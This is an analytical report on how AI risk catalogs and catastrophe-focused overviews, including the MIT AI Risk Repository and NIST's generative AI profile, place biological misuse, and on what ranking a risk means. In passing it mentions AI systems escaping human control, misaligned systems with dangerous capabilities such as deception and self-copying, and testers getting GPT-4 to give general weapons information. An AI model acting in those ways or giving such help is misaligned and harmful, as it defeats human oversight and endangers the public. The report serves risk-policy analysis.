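# Where AI Risk Documents Place Biological Misuse: Catalogs of All Harms Compared with Overviews of Catastrophe

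## What are the two kinds of AI risk document, and what does it mean to rank a risk in them?

Governments, universities, companies and campaign groups have written dozens of documents that set out the harms artificial intelligence could cause. Some, which this report calls all-harms catalogs, try to list every harm, large or small, including discrimination, leaks of private data, fraud, lost jobs, weapons and the electricity use of data centers. Others, called catastrophe-focused overviews, cover only disasters that would kill great numbers of people or from which humanity could not recover. Biological weapons appear in very different places in the two kinds, and readers may mistake their position for a judgment of how bad an AI-assisted biological attack would be.

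Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain one catalog, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and classifications and sorts them into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers people using AI to build or use weapons, including malicious software, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. It sits between subdomains on disinformation and fraud.

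*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It covers four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, a race between AI developers, accidents inside organizations, and AI systems that escape human control. Bioterrorism is the first danger it treats in detail. It has no chapter on biased decisions or copyright.

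### The terms

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of AI to help make, obtain or release a biological weapon. One example is a person with no laboratory training asking a chatbot how to get hold of a dangerous virus. The term excludes accidents, such as a scientist unintentionally letting a virus escape. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. The victims can be animals or plants as well as people, so a fungus deliberately spread over wheat fields would qualify.

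Many authors write about CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks rather than biology alone. Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which members of a cult killed 13 people with a nerve agent. That attack was chemical, so it counts as CBRN but not as biological. Nerve agents do not spread from person to person as some germs do, and the most harm they could do is much lower. A reader therefore cannot infer how authors rate biology from a score they give to CBRN as a whole.

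Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what the person could do with other tools. If 2 novices in 100 finish a laboratory procedure with an internet search and 6 in 100 finish it with a chatbot, the uplift can be stated as 4 percentage points or as a tripling. (These figures are invented, as are those in the next few paragraphs.) Uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group can use, since a chatbot that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to people who already own the textbook.

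Whether a document includes a risk depends on its scope threshold and its evidence bar. The scope threshold is the level of harm a risk must reach to be included. Hendrycks and colleagues write about "catastrophic events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people", and a chatbot that invents a refund policy falls well below that threshold. The evidence bar is how much empirical support a risk needs to be included. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets a fairly high bar in its voluntary guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which covers risks with an existing base of evidence and leaves out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately set a low bar. They include some risks that they concede AI systems cannot yet contribute to, arguing that by the time the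 evidence arrives it may be too late to act.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. Risk is something else: NIST defines it as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and Bengio and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. The usual method of combining the two is expected harm, in which one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its size and adds up the results:

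expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Suppose bad medical advice from chatbots kills 1,000 people every year, while an engineered pandemic has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. The pandemic's expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000,000, which is also 1,000 deaths a year. The two risks are equal by this measure, though the pandemic would be a thousand times more severe if it happened.

Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from rare, very large outcomes. Suppose biological misuse has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills a million people, and also kills ten people a year in small attacks. Its expected harm is 1,010 deaths a year, of which 1,000, or 99%, is tail risk. Yet a ten-year log of incidents has about a 99% chance of containing no pandemic. So a document with a strict evidence requirement can leave out a risk whose expected harm equals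 that of one it includes, even if its author considers the two equally severe.

### Five things "rank" can mean

To say that a document ranks biological misuse high or low could mean any of five things.

A risk's position in the list is the easiest sign of rank to see and the easiest to produce by accident. The published paper on the MIT repository numbers the weapons subdomain 4.2 and fraud 4.3. On the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are swapped, presumably without any change in how serious MIT considers either risk.

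The share of entries or pages given to a risk seems a better guide to its rank, since filling space takes effort. But in a catalog compiled from other people's lists, that share mostly reflects how often earlier writers mentioned the risk. Slattery and colleagues found the welfare of AI systems in 3% of the frameworks they reviewed, and the risks of many AI systems interacting in 7%. They treat these low numbers as gaps that future authors should fill, so on their reading a small share is not evidence that a subject is unimportant.

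Biological risks can also have their own category or share one. Bengio and colleagues pair them with chemical risks, NIST has a single entry for all of CBRN, and the MIT repository puts weapons together with cyberattacks. Anyone who later rates the categories gives a shared category one score, which cannot be split into separate scores for, for example, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Of the five, only an explicit severity rating is meant to measure severity. The authors or a panel of experts rate how bad each risk is. Slattery and colleagues say that their repository could not capture likelihood or severity, and they would like others to do that work. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), reported on a study that attempted it. Experts judged 24 AI risks against a stated definition of a catastrophic outcome: more than a million deaths, more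 than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. The order of the risks can still depend on whether experts are asked how bad each one would be or how likely it is to be that bad.

The last meaning of rank is the set of actions attached to a risk, namely the tests a developer must run and the results that would oblige it to hold a model back. Bengio and colleagues describe safety frameworks in which AI companies commit in advance to specific measures once a model reaches a certain level of capability; 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. That year several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a much lower bar for acting than evidence that the danger had materialized.

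These measures need not agree. Imagine a company whose risk register (its internal list of risks) has 100 entries under five headings, in this order:

| Position | Heading | Entries | Severity (1–5) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud and scams | 38 | 2 | Warn users |
| 2 | False information | 27 | 2 | Label AI-made content |
| 3 | Biased decisions | 21 | 3 | Audit once a year |
| 4 | Job losses | 10 | 3 | Watch employment figures |
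| 5 | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 4 | 5 | Test before release; hold the model back if it fails |

The company's document lists biological misuse last, with the fewest entries and no heading of its own. But it also rates biological misuse as the most severe risk and assigns it the only action that can stop a product. A reader who judged the company's concerns by the order of the list would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who judged them by the right-hand column.

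The company sorted the table's headings by number of entries, so a heading's position reflects its share of the entries and adds no separate evidence beyond that share. In alphabetical order, weapons would move from fifth place to second, just behind biased decisions, but would return to fifth if the heading were shortened to "Weapons".

The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, gathered experts from companies, universities and public bodies to write *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of risks from the most capable AI systems. The survey has five headings, with misuse and crime first and catastrophic and existential risks last. It describes the evidence for misuse and crime as strong, with many incidents and fast growth, but says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic events remain poorly understood. Yet its most demanding precautions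 apply where consequences "may be widespread and difficult to reverse", which is nearly word for word its definition of catastrophic risk. In those cases it calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before release, thresholds fixed in advance, and the means to roll a system back or shut it down.

Biological misuse does not have a single position there. Access to dangerous knowledge is listed under misuse and crime, the first heading. But a warning from biosecurity experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse appears in the argument that risks with few incidents so far, including catastrophic risks, still need assessment. Going by list position alone, one could therefore rank biological misuse first or last.

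### What each kind of document is for

Part of the disagreement among the measures comes from what the authors wanted their documents to do.

A catalog helps its users check that they haven't overlooked a risk. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organizations use the 24 subdomains "as a checklist during design reviews", that auditors build their protocols around the seven domains, and that companies show diligence by recording how they dealt with each relevant subdomain. Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT group behind the project, also called it a checklist at the launch in 2024. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, he hoped it would reveal cases where everyone attends to one risk and overlooks others of similar importance, and outside experts would later rate the level of each risk. His concern had some basis, since the frameworks the team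 had reviewed by then mentioned, on average, 34% of the 23 subdomains listed at the time, and none mentioned them all.

The worst fault a checklist can have is a missing item. The order matters little if someone goes through every item. A hospital buying software to read X-rays will spend weeks on privacy and on unequal performance across patient groups, and perhaps a minute on weapons. It spends so little time on weapons because of what the software can do, not because a pandemic would be mild. The people who wrote the checklist had no reason to put pandemics first.

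An overview of catastrophe is an argument to readers who may need convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they wrote for a wide audience, unlike in most of their work, using stories and a simplified style, and that they hope to inspire collective efforts to make AI safe. They ask "what could go wrong?" and then propose measures well beyond an ordinary design review, such as restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable. Writers with that purpose have good reason to begin with a danger that readers will grasp quickly, and most people already know that plagues are terrible. That could explain why the overview opens with bioterrorism, even if Hendrycks and colleagues feared something else more. Their four sources of risk don't show which danger they consider worst either, because they distinguish the sources by cause (intentional, structural, accidental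 and internal) and not by severity.

Authors who can open with any risk and choose engineered pandemics probably don't consider them minor, and everything in the document has already met their high threshold for inclusion. But scope can also reflect reasons other than severity. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in 2025 but dropped them from their 2026 edition. The reasons they give are that they wanted to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high, and to complement a United Nations panel that looks at the broader concerns. Their edition fits neither of the two kinds neatly, since it has chapters on both labor markets and biological weapons. It lists biological and chemical risks last of four under malicious use.

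When a catalog files biological weapons in a shared subdomain and an overview begins with them, the two groups of writers may disagree about severity, or one may have been writing a checklist and the other an argument. Of the five measures, an explicit rating would show most directly how severe a group thinks a risk is, but the MIT repository has no ratings of its own. The other four measures can all change for reasons unrelated to how many people might die.

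## Where does the MIT AI Risk Repository file biological weapons, and how did they get there?

Slattery and colleagues file biological weapons in subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which also covers malicious software, armed drones, powerful explosives, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 24 subdomains covers biology alone.

The definition of 4.2 mentions biology in a single word, in a bracketed list of weapon types. The team's longer description, in the paper's supplement, opens with hackers who use AI to write malware and mentions biology twice. They write that AI with specialized knowledge of bioengineering could make it easier for more people to design new biological weapons and, later, that an attacker could use AI to choose where to release a biological agent. The real case they give right after the bioengineering point involves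 chemical weapons rather than biological ones. In 2022, a small pharmaceutical company used generative AI to come up with 40,000 nerve agents in less than six hours.

### How the team built the list

The repository's team began on 4 April 2024 by searching Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers, which host papers before journals review them. They looked for records that combined a term for AI with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search found more than 17,000 records, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory. Two researchers screened them using software that learns from a reviewer's decisions and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. The team then asked the selected documents' authors and other experts what was missing, and checked the works those documents cited and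 the works that cited them. By August 2024 they had collected 777 risks from 43 documents.

The repository's compilers copied each risk into a spreadsheet with its original name, description and page number. A single reviewer then assigned each risk to a subdomain based on the authors' wording, not on what they might have meant. When a risk fit more than one subdomain, as many did, the reviewer picked the most relevant one, so the repository counts every risk once.

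According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 documents in December 2024, 9 in April 2025 and 9 in December 2025. It chose these 31 from the 122 that people recommended between May 2024 and December 2025. The additions brought the total to 74 documents and 1,725 risks. The 2024 version had 23 subdomains, and the team has since added only one, which covers the risks of many AI systems interacting.

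Biological weapons stayed in the same subdomain, though some of the newer documents give them more prominence. A paper by Chin, added in December 2025, covers six catastrophic risks and lists CBRN threats and cyber offense separately. The repository has entries for Chin's paper in only five subdomains, presumably because both of those items were filed under 4.2.

### The overlap with dangerous capabilities

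Some of the material on weapons is in a different domain, under subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which covers systems whose skills could cause mass harm. These skills include weapons development, deception, persuasion, hacking and the ability to copy themselves. Slattery and colleagues say the harm may come from a malicious person, a malfunction, or a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In one of their examples, a model gives a human collaborator step-by-step guidance on making a weapon, which is hard to tell apart from a person using a model to make one.

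The reviewers still had to choose a subdomain, and the repository's other classification suggests how they did it. Each risk is also labeled by who or what causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the AI goes into use. A human is labeled as the cause of 76% of the entries in 4.2, while the AI is labeled as the cause of 90% of those in 7.2.

So the subdomain often depends on the wording of the original. In an invented example, a reviewer who follows the wording would probably file "Terrorists could use chatbots to design a virus" under 4.2 and "Chatbots may soon be able to design a virus" under 7.2, although both writers may be worried about the same pandemic. By a count of the team's own table, thirteen documents have entries in both subdomains, and another six have entries in 7.2 but not in 4.2.

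The team created subdomain 7.2 late in the process by splitting a category about AI systems pursuing their own goals, separating what such systems can do from how they behave. The subdomain wasn't originally meant for weapons. Someone who filters the database for 4.2 alone will miss any biological material filed under 7.2.

### What the counts measure

The team reports each subdomain's share of all entries and the share of documents with at least one entry in it. These are the figures for the two weapons-related subdomains and some of the others, from the 2024 and 2026 editions of the paper.

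| Subdomain | Entries, 2024 | Entries, 2026 | Documents, 2024 | Documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 8% | 59% | 56% |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 6% | 8% | 34% | 33% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 8% | 7% | 46% | 49% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 8% | 6% | 63% | 63% |
| **4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons, mass harm** | 5% | 5% | 54% | 60% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 5% | 20% | 26% |
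| 4.3 Fraud and scams | 4% | 5% | 34% | 37% |

Subdomain 4.2 appears in 43 of the 72 documents that had any entries the team could code. It ranks second of 24 by number of documents, behind only unfair discrimination, but ties for seventh by number of entries.

The gap arises because authors split some subjects much more finely than others. Five percent of 1,725 is about 86 entries, though because of rounding and uncodable risks the real number could be about 70 to 95. That is roughly two entries for each document that touches on the subject, compared with five or six for toxic content. Someone designing tests for a chatbot has good reason to list hate speech, pornography, profanity and violent material separately, but may need only one entry for weapons. An author who is very worried about engineered pandemics can contribute the same single entry as one who has hardly thought about them.

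The share of documents that mention a risk is a better guide to how widely people worry about it, and that share has risen since 2024 for both weapons-related subdomains. Part of the rise may come from which documents people chose to recommend. Recent additions include a UK government paper written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and a risk framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, both of which have entries in subdomains 4.2 and 7.2.

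None of these numbers is specific to biology, however. A document counts toward the 60% even if hacking is the only 4.2 risk it covers. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, counts because it lists AI-written code for cyberattacks as a danger, but none of its entries concerns any other kind of weapon.

Slattery and colleagues give no separate figure for biological weapons. The biological entries in 4.2 must make up less than 5% of the database, because 4.2 also covers hacking. The database is free to copy and includes quotations and page numbers, so someone could filter it for 4.2 and 7.2 and count the entries that name pathogens or toxins. They would first have to decide whether to count entries that refer only to "CBRN" or "weapons", and that choice could change the total a good deal.

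### A category inherited from a list about language models

The repository's team adapted its categories from Weidinger's taxonomy, using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers take the published classification that best suits their purpose, try to sort their material with it, and change it wherever something doesn't fit. The team chose Weidinger's because it was one of the most comprehensive, and because it and its companion papers of 2021 and 2023 were among the most cited in the review. The taxonomy covered only language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

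Weidinger and colleagues had sorted 20 risks into six areas. Four of the risks were malicious uses, and the table shows what happened to them.

| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | After the first 100 coded risks | Current paper |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Making disinformation cheaper and more effective | 4.1 Disinformation and manipulation at scale | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale |
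| 4.2 Assisting code generation for cyber security threats | 4.2 Use of AI for cyberattacks, weapon development, or mass harm | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |
| 4.3 Facilitating fraud, scam, and targeted manipulation | 4.3 Use of AI for fraud, scam, and targeted manipulation | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation |
| 4.4 Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | no entry of its own | part of 4.1 |
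| no entry | 7.5 Lethal autonomous weapons | part of 4.2 |

One researcher added weapons in the first revision of Weidinger's list, after using the list to sort 100 risks and discussing the results with a colleague. An entry about computer code became one about cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The team recorded no reason for this change in its log, but it did record a general rule. When a risk belonged in one of Weidinger's areas but matched none of the entries there, the team either made a new entry or widened the name of an old one. It made new entries for race dynamics and governance failure, and added weapons by widening the name of an existing entry.

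The weapons wording may instead have come from outside those 100 risks. In the same revision, the team borrowed matching descriptions from Weidinger's 2021 and 2023 papers, and the log doesn't show which wording came from them. All three Weidinger papers have entries in 4.2, but this doesn't establish that the wording came from them, because the 2022 paper is included only for hacking.

Biological weapons never had their own entry. Autonomous weapons had one in that first revision, number 7.5, under the capability and safety of AI systems, but Slattery and colleagues removed it after considering the next 100 risks. They now treat these weapons mostly as a matter of deliberate decisions by the humans who control them, and so place them under malicious use.

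The order of the domains also comes from Weidinger. The 2022 list runs from discrimination through information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses and human-computer interaction to environmental and socioeconomic harms. The repository's first six domains keep that order, and the team added a seventh for failures of AI systems. Malicious use is fourth because it was fourth on that list, which was about language models, and weapons are numbered 4.2 because cyberattack code previously had that number. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative swapped the numbers of weapons and fraud on its website, it barely changed the wording of either definition.

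### How bioterrorism becomes a row

The repository team's literature search missed the Center for AI Safety's overview, which opens its detailed treatment of dangers with bioterrorism. The team added the paper through its consultation with experts. The search may have missed it because Hendrycks and colleagues called it an overview. The team lists "overview" among its search terms, but the search it ran used only "framework", "taxonomy" and "review".

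For each document it included, the team filled in a template with the name and description of each risk category and subcategory, and the page number. The page number shows roughly how early a risk appears in the original, but no listed field records how many pages the risk takes up or how many deaths the authors fear. The reviewer then sorted the risks. Hendrycks and colleagues had arranged theirs in four chapters by cause, but the repository divides them among six subdomains: influence at scale, weapons, concentration of power, competition between developers, governance failure, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Bioterrorism goes in subdomain 4.2. The sentence about bioengineering in its description cites their overview and a Singaporean catalog of tests for language models.

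Bioterrorism should get the causal labels human, intentional and post-deployment, because a bioterrorist is a person acting on purpose and the team's coding guide uses "AI may be used to create bioweapons" as its example of a risk that arises after deployment. This is the most common combination in the database, with 18% of all risks. Each row has equal weight in the percentages, so an entry on bioterrorism, the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues put first, counts as much as one on plagiarized coursework.

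### Which documents and which facts the team left out

The repository excludes the reports that biosecurity specialists write solely about biological risk. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they left out any document that dealt with only one category of risk. They added this rule after registering their plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. Their own example of an excluded document is a paper solely about types of unfair decision-making, so the rule isn't aimed at biology. But it means that the people who know most about biological weapons affect the count only if they also contribute to a general list, or if someone writing a general list has read their work.

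The rule did not keep out every specialist work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, has entries only in the subdomain on interacting AI systems, which the team added after 2024. The description of that subdomain is based largely on Hammond's paper, and all the subdomain's entries come from five documents. So a detailed treatment of one subject can lead to a separate subdomain for it. If the team had admitted an equally detailed classification of biological risks, it might have split 4.2 in the same way.

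They also recorded how often authors mention a risk but not its likelihood or severity, although an expert who reviewed an early version suggested adding both because policymakers would want to know. Counting mentions suits the question they were asking. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), Peter Slattery, who leads the project, said that the database shows some risks getting more attention than others, and that he was surprised how seldom authors brought up AI welfare or competition between developers. A count can reveal neglected subjects like these, but it can't show whether biological weapons get as much attention as they deserve, because that depends on how likely and how severe an attack would be.

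### The objection to a flat list

A list with no weights makes unequal risks look equal. In the 2026 figures, weapons and fraud each have 5% of the entries, and the fraud subdomain includes students who hand in essays written by AI. Toxic content, which includes profanity, has 8%. A risk officer who divided a year's attention evenly among the 24 subdomains would give about 4% of it to subdomain 4.2, which covers malware and drones as well as biological weapons. Nobody on the team recommends doing this, but they do recommend using the subdomains as a checklist, and users can easily give every item on a checklist equal attention.

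The team says that ranking the risks is a separate job that comes later. According to MIT CSAIL's 2024 announcement, experts would first prioritize the risks, and the researchers would then examine public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' responses were in proportion to the experts' concerns. Slattery also said in his interview that he expected the repository to need some modification before it was useful for most audiences.

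This makes sense as a research plan. The list had to exist before experts could rate it, and if the ten authors had added their own ratings while compiling it, users could not have distinguished those ratings from the material taken from other people's work. But the plan was less helpful to early users. More than 35,000 people used the website in its first week, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and they had no ratings to consult.

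## How do NIST's generative AI profile and other broad catalogs treat biological weapons?

NIST published its generative AI profile, the best-known American catalog, in July 2024 as a supplement to its general AI risk framework. The profile is for organizations that build or use generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). It defines 12 risks and suggests actions against them. Biological weapons fall under the first risk, "CBRN Information or Capabilities", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The MIT repository places them in the fourth of its seven domains, in a subdomain they share with malware. NIST's list is alphabetical, so its order doesn't show that NIST worries more about biological weapons than the MIT team does.

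### The order of the list

NIST released a draft for public comment in April 2024. These are the risks in the draft and in the final version.

| Position | Draft, April 2024 | Final version, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **CBRN Information** | **CBRN Information or Capabilities** |
| 2 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| 3 | Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
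| 4 | Data Privacy | Data Privacy |
| 5 | Environmental | Environmental Impacts |
| 6 | Human-AI Configuration | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |
| 7 | Information Integrity | Human-AI Configuration |
| 8 | Information Security | Information Integrity |
| 9 | Intellectual Property | Information Security |
| 10 | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Intellectual Property |
| 11 | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content |
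| 12 | Value Chain and Component Integration | Value Chain and Component Integration |

(Confabulation is NIST's word for AI stating false things with confidence. Information integrity covers misleading content, including disinformation.)

Both columns are in alphabetical order, which also explains the one large move between the versions. Bias was eleventh in the draft because its heading began with "Toxicity". NIST then moved most of the material on hateful speech to the third category and renamed the rest "Harmful Bias", which put it sixth.

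CBRN comes first in NIST's profile because the risks are listed alphabetically and the category is named by its abbreviation. Armed forces used to call the same group of weapons NBC, for nuclear, biological and chemical. Under that name the category would have been tenth, between intellectual property and obscene content, and under a heading that began with "Weapons" it would have been last.

NIST does not mention alphabetical order where it introduces the list. Its draft asked commenters whether to sort the 12 risks into technical risks, misuse by humans, and risks to society. In the final version, NIST kept the single list and put a possible grouping of this kind in a footnote. That grouping lists the technical risks first and CBRN at the start of the misuse group, which would have made CBRN the sixth risk.

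*Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, a summary of the profile that the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote for clients, introduces a list of seven risks with the words "Among the most significant risks identified by NIST". CBRN comes first, followed by confabulation, privacy, environmental impacts, information integrity, intellectual property and obscene content. NIST had not called any of its 12 risks the most significant. The firm chose seven and kept them in NIST's alphabetical order, which makes the list look like a ranking with CBRN at the top.

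The lawyers may well have thought CBRN belonged there, but their selection left out harmful bias and information security, which includes AI-assisted hacking, while keeping environmental impacts, to which NIST devotes very few actions. The misreading could have practical effects because the same summary advises companies that following NIST's practices may help them defend against negligence claims. A compliance officer with limited time might reasonably start with the risks the lawyers listed first.

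### What NIST wrote about CBRN

NIST defines the risk as AI making it easier to find or combine "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous substances. Much of the information an attacker would want is already public, and NIST is concerned that a chatbot could analyze and combine it for someone with no scientific training.

The discussion that follows is mostly about biology and chemistry and contains nothing specific to nuclear or radiological weapons. NIST distinguishes chatbots from biological and chemical design tools, which are specialized systems trained on scientific data. It warns that these tools may be able to do things chatbots can't, such as devise new harmful agents.

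NIST cites studies by OpenAI and by RAND, an American research institute, and concludes that chatbots gave people planning a biological attack "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries." Making, storing and using an agent would still take expertise, materials and equipment. NIST adds that AI's effect will depend on what stops attackers. A chatbot could help a great deal if they lack information, but might help much less if they lack laboratory skill.

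The draft reported that testers had got GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to give general information on unconventional weapons, including vulnerable targets and companies that could build a weapon. It presented this alongside the same conclusion about search engines. The final discussion omits the GPT-4 evidence, so it gives less reason for alarm than the draft, even though the final heading is broader.

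The CBRN entry fits poorly with NIST's own evidence standard, which is meant to exclude speculation about future systems. The entry begins "In the future", reports that the models of the day gave minimal help, and concedes that some of the capabilities it describes "lie beyond the reach of existing GAI tools". One defense is that the studies of those models are themselves an evidence base, even though they found a small effect. On that reading, the standard requires only that a risk has been studied, even if the studies didn't find it to be large.

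NIST's treatment of jobs shows that evidence alone did not determine which risks got their own category. Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, complained that NIST had ignored requests from numerous groups for a category on labor markets and the workplace (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). NIST mentions labor markets only as an example of effects beyond a single organization, and notes that few studies had looked at generative AI in particular. Studies of chatbots and biological weapons were also few, yet NIST included a category that covers those weapons.

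The most likely explanation for the difference is what the government had asked NIST to do. NIST wrote the profile because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told it to, and that order had a section on AI and CBRN threats. An agency carrying out the order could hardly have left CBRN off its list. The inclusion of biological weapons therefore reflects official concern about them, and it would do so wherever they appeared in the list.

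### What biosecurity specialists wanted changed

In its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, dated 2 June 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected to the draft's treatment of biology. It asked NIST to rename the category to "CBRN Capabilities", to separate the four kinds of weapon, or to do both. It also asked NIST to include actions for every stage of a model's life.

They thought "CBRN Information" was too broad because it would include a lot of harmless material. General facts about *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, are information about a biological weapon, but vets also need them. The draft's phrase "dangerous biological materials" was also too broad. It could apply to a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction as well as to a virus that could start a pandemic.

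They also thought the category was too narrow because some of the worst possibilities have little to do with information, such as a robotic laboratory that could make a pathogen from scratch without help. They worried too about AI that tutors a beginner through the practical difficulties of laboratory work, which is different from looking up a fact.

Their proposed definition would have limited the category to AI capabilities that could enable "high-consequence (ie, societal-level) harms" to people, animals, plants or the environment. A poisoning that killed one person would fall outside it. Catastrophe-focused overviews use this kind of threshold, but here it would apply to one entry in a general catalog. The researchers also named two dangers to put first: AI that makes it much easier to bring back extinct or laboratory-only viruses that could start a pandemic, and AI that makes it much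 easier to create new pandemic pathogens. They reasoned that organizations have limited resources and should begin with unacceptable risks instead of assessing every possible misuse of biology.

Those who proposed splitting the CBRN category argued that organizations would need different precautions for different weapons. They wrote that biological design tools were advancing quickly, while nuclear and radiological tools were not keeping pace, and that a precaution suited to a protein-design model might be useless against a nuclear risk. They also said that they were experts only on biological risks and were not commenting on the threat from chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

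Their second request concerned timing. They pointed to four actions in the draft that dealt with CBRN information in training data, and argued that removing such data could not be enough. The developers of Evo, a biological design model, had left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) for safety reasons. But anyone could download Evo's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for free. Less than a month after its release, someone had retrained it on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. That work was not an attack, but it shows that later users can train a model on the kind of data its developer left out.

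NIST met them part of the way. The final heading adds "or Capabilities", the definition adds "design capabilities", and the vague phrase about biological materials has become "dangerous materials or agents". The final version also has CBRN actions for testing before development and for monitoring after release. The four kinds of weapon remain together, and the definition has no threshold of severity. (Other people commented on the draft as well, so the changes may not be due to Johns Hopkins.)

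NIST and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security drew different lessons from the same OpenAI study. Experts with access to GPT-4 had scored better on all five measures of planning a biological attack, but not by a statistically significant margin. NIST took this to mean that the models of the time gave minimal assistance. The Center saw a hint that later models might give real help, and wanted organizations to plan for that. These readings are compatible, since one is about 2023 and the other about the future, but they lead to different entries in a catalog.

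### Counting the actions

The profile suggests 212 actions, and NIST tagged each one with the risks it addresses. The share of actions tagged with a risk is a measure of how much of the profile's practical advice deals with that risk. Most actions have more than one tag, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Risk | Actions with this tag | Share of 212 | Actions with only this tag |
|---|---|---|---|
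| Information integrity | 73 | 34% | 24 |
| Harmful bias | 57 | 27% | 13 |
| Information security | 51 | 24% | 11 |
| **CBRN** | **31** | **15%** | **0** |
| Environmental impacts | 4 | 2% | 3 |

CBRN, the first risk on NIST's list, has fewer than half as many tags as information integrity. It is also the only one of these five risks with no action of its own, since every action tagged CBRN has at least one other tag. Only eight of the 31 actions tagged CBRN mention CBRN or weapons in their text, and none singles out biology. The rest are general measures, such as protecting whistleblowers or consulting the people a system affects.

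(Davis Wright Tremaine gave the number of actions as over 400. That is probably a figure from the draft, whose tables of actions took up about 50 pages against about 35 in the final version. Miller reported more than 200.)

NIST says that its suggested actions mainly address four subjects: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of content came from. The public working group that advised NIST limited itself to these four. Provenance records help against fake images and doctored text, not biological weapons, and the tables contain many actions about them, such as watermarking, training staff to read content labels, and surveying users on whether they believe what they see. Nearly all of these actions count toward information integrity, so the large number in that category doesn't show that NIST cared more about disinformation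 than about biological weapons.

Harmful bias has nearly twice as many tags as CBRN, but NIST tagged CBRN, and not bias, on three actions that could keep a model off the market or take it out of use: setting minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision, planning how to halt development or deployment when the risk is unacceptable, and retraining or retiring models that perform outside set limits. NIST also makes two suggestions that have no counterpart for copyright: bringing in national security professionals where a system may raise CBRN risks, and preparing a test plan for CBRN and hacking abilities before developing a highly capable model.

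CBRN is not the only risk in this group, since information security has several actions about shutting systems down. The profile is voluntary, so an organization can ignore all of it. Even so, these few actions show more clearly than the order of the 12 headings which risks NIST considered serious enough to stop a product.

NIST leaves the ranking of risks to its readers. It suggests that organizations allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of harm. One of its actions is to keep an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, but it tags that action only with harmful bias.

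### The profile since 2024

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the profile. The profile was never binding, and NIST still publishes it. Its catalog record was updated in April 2026.

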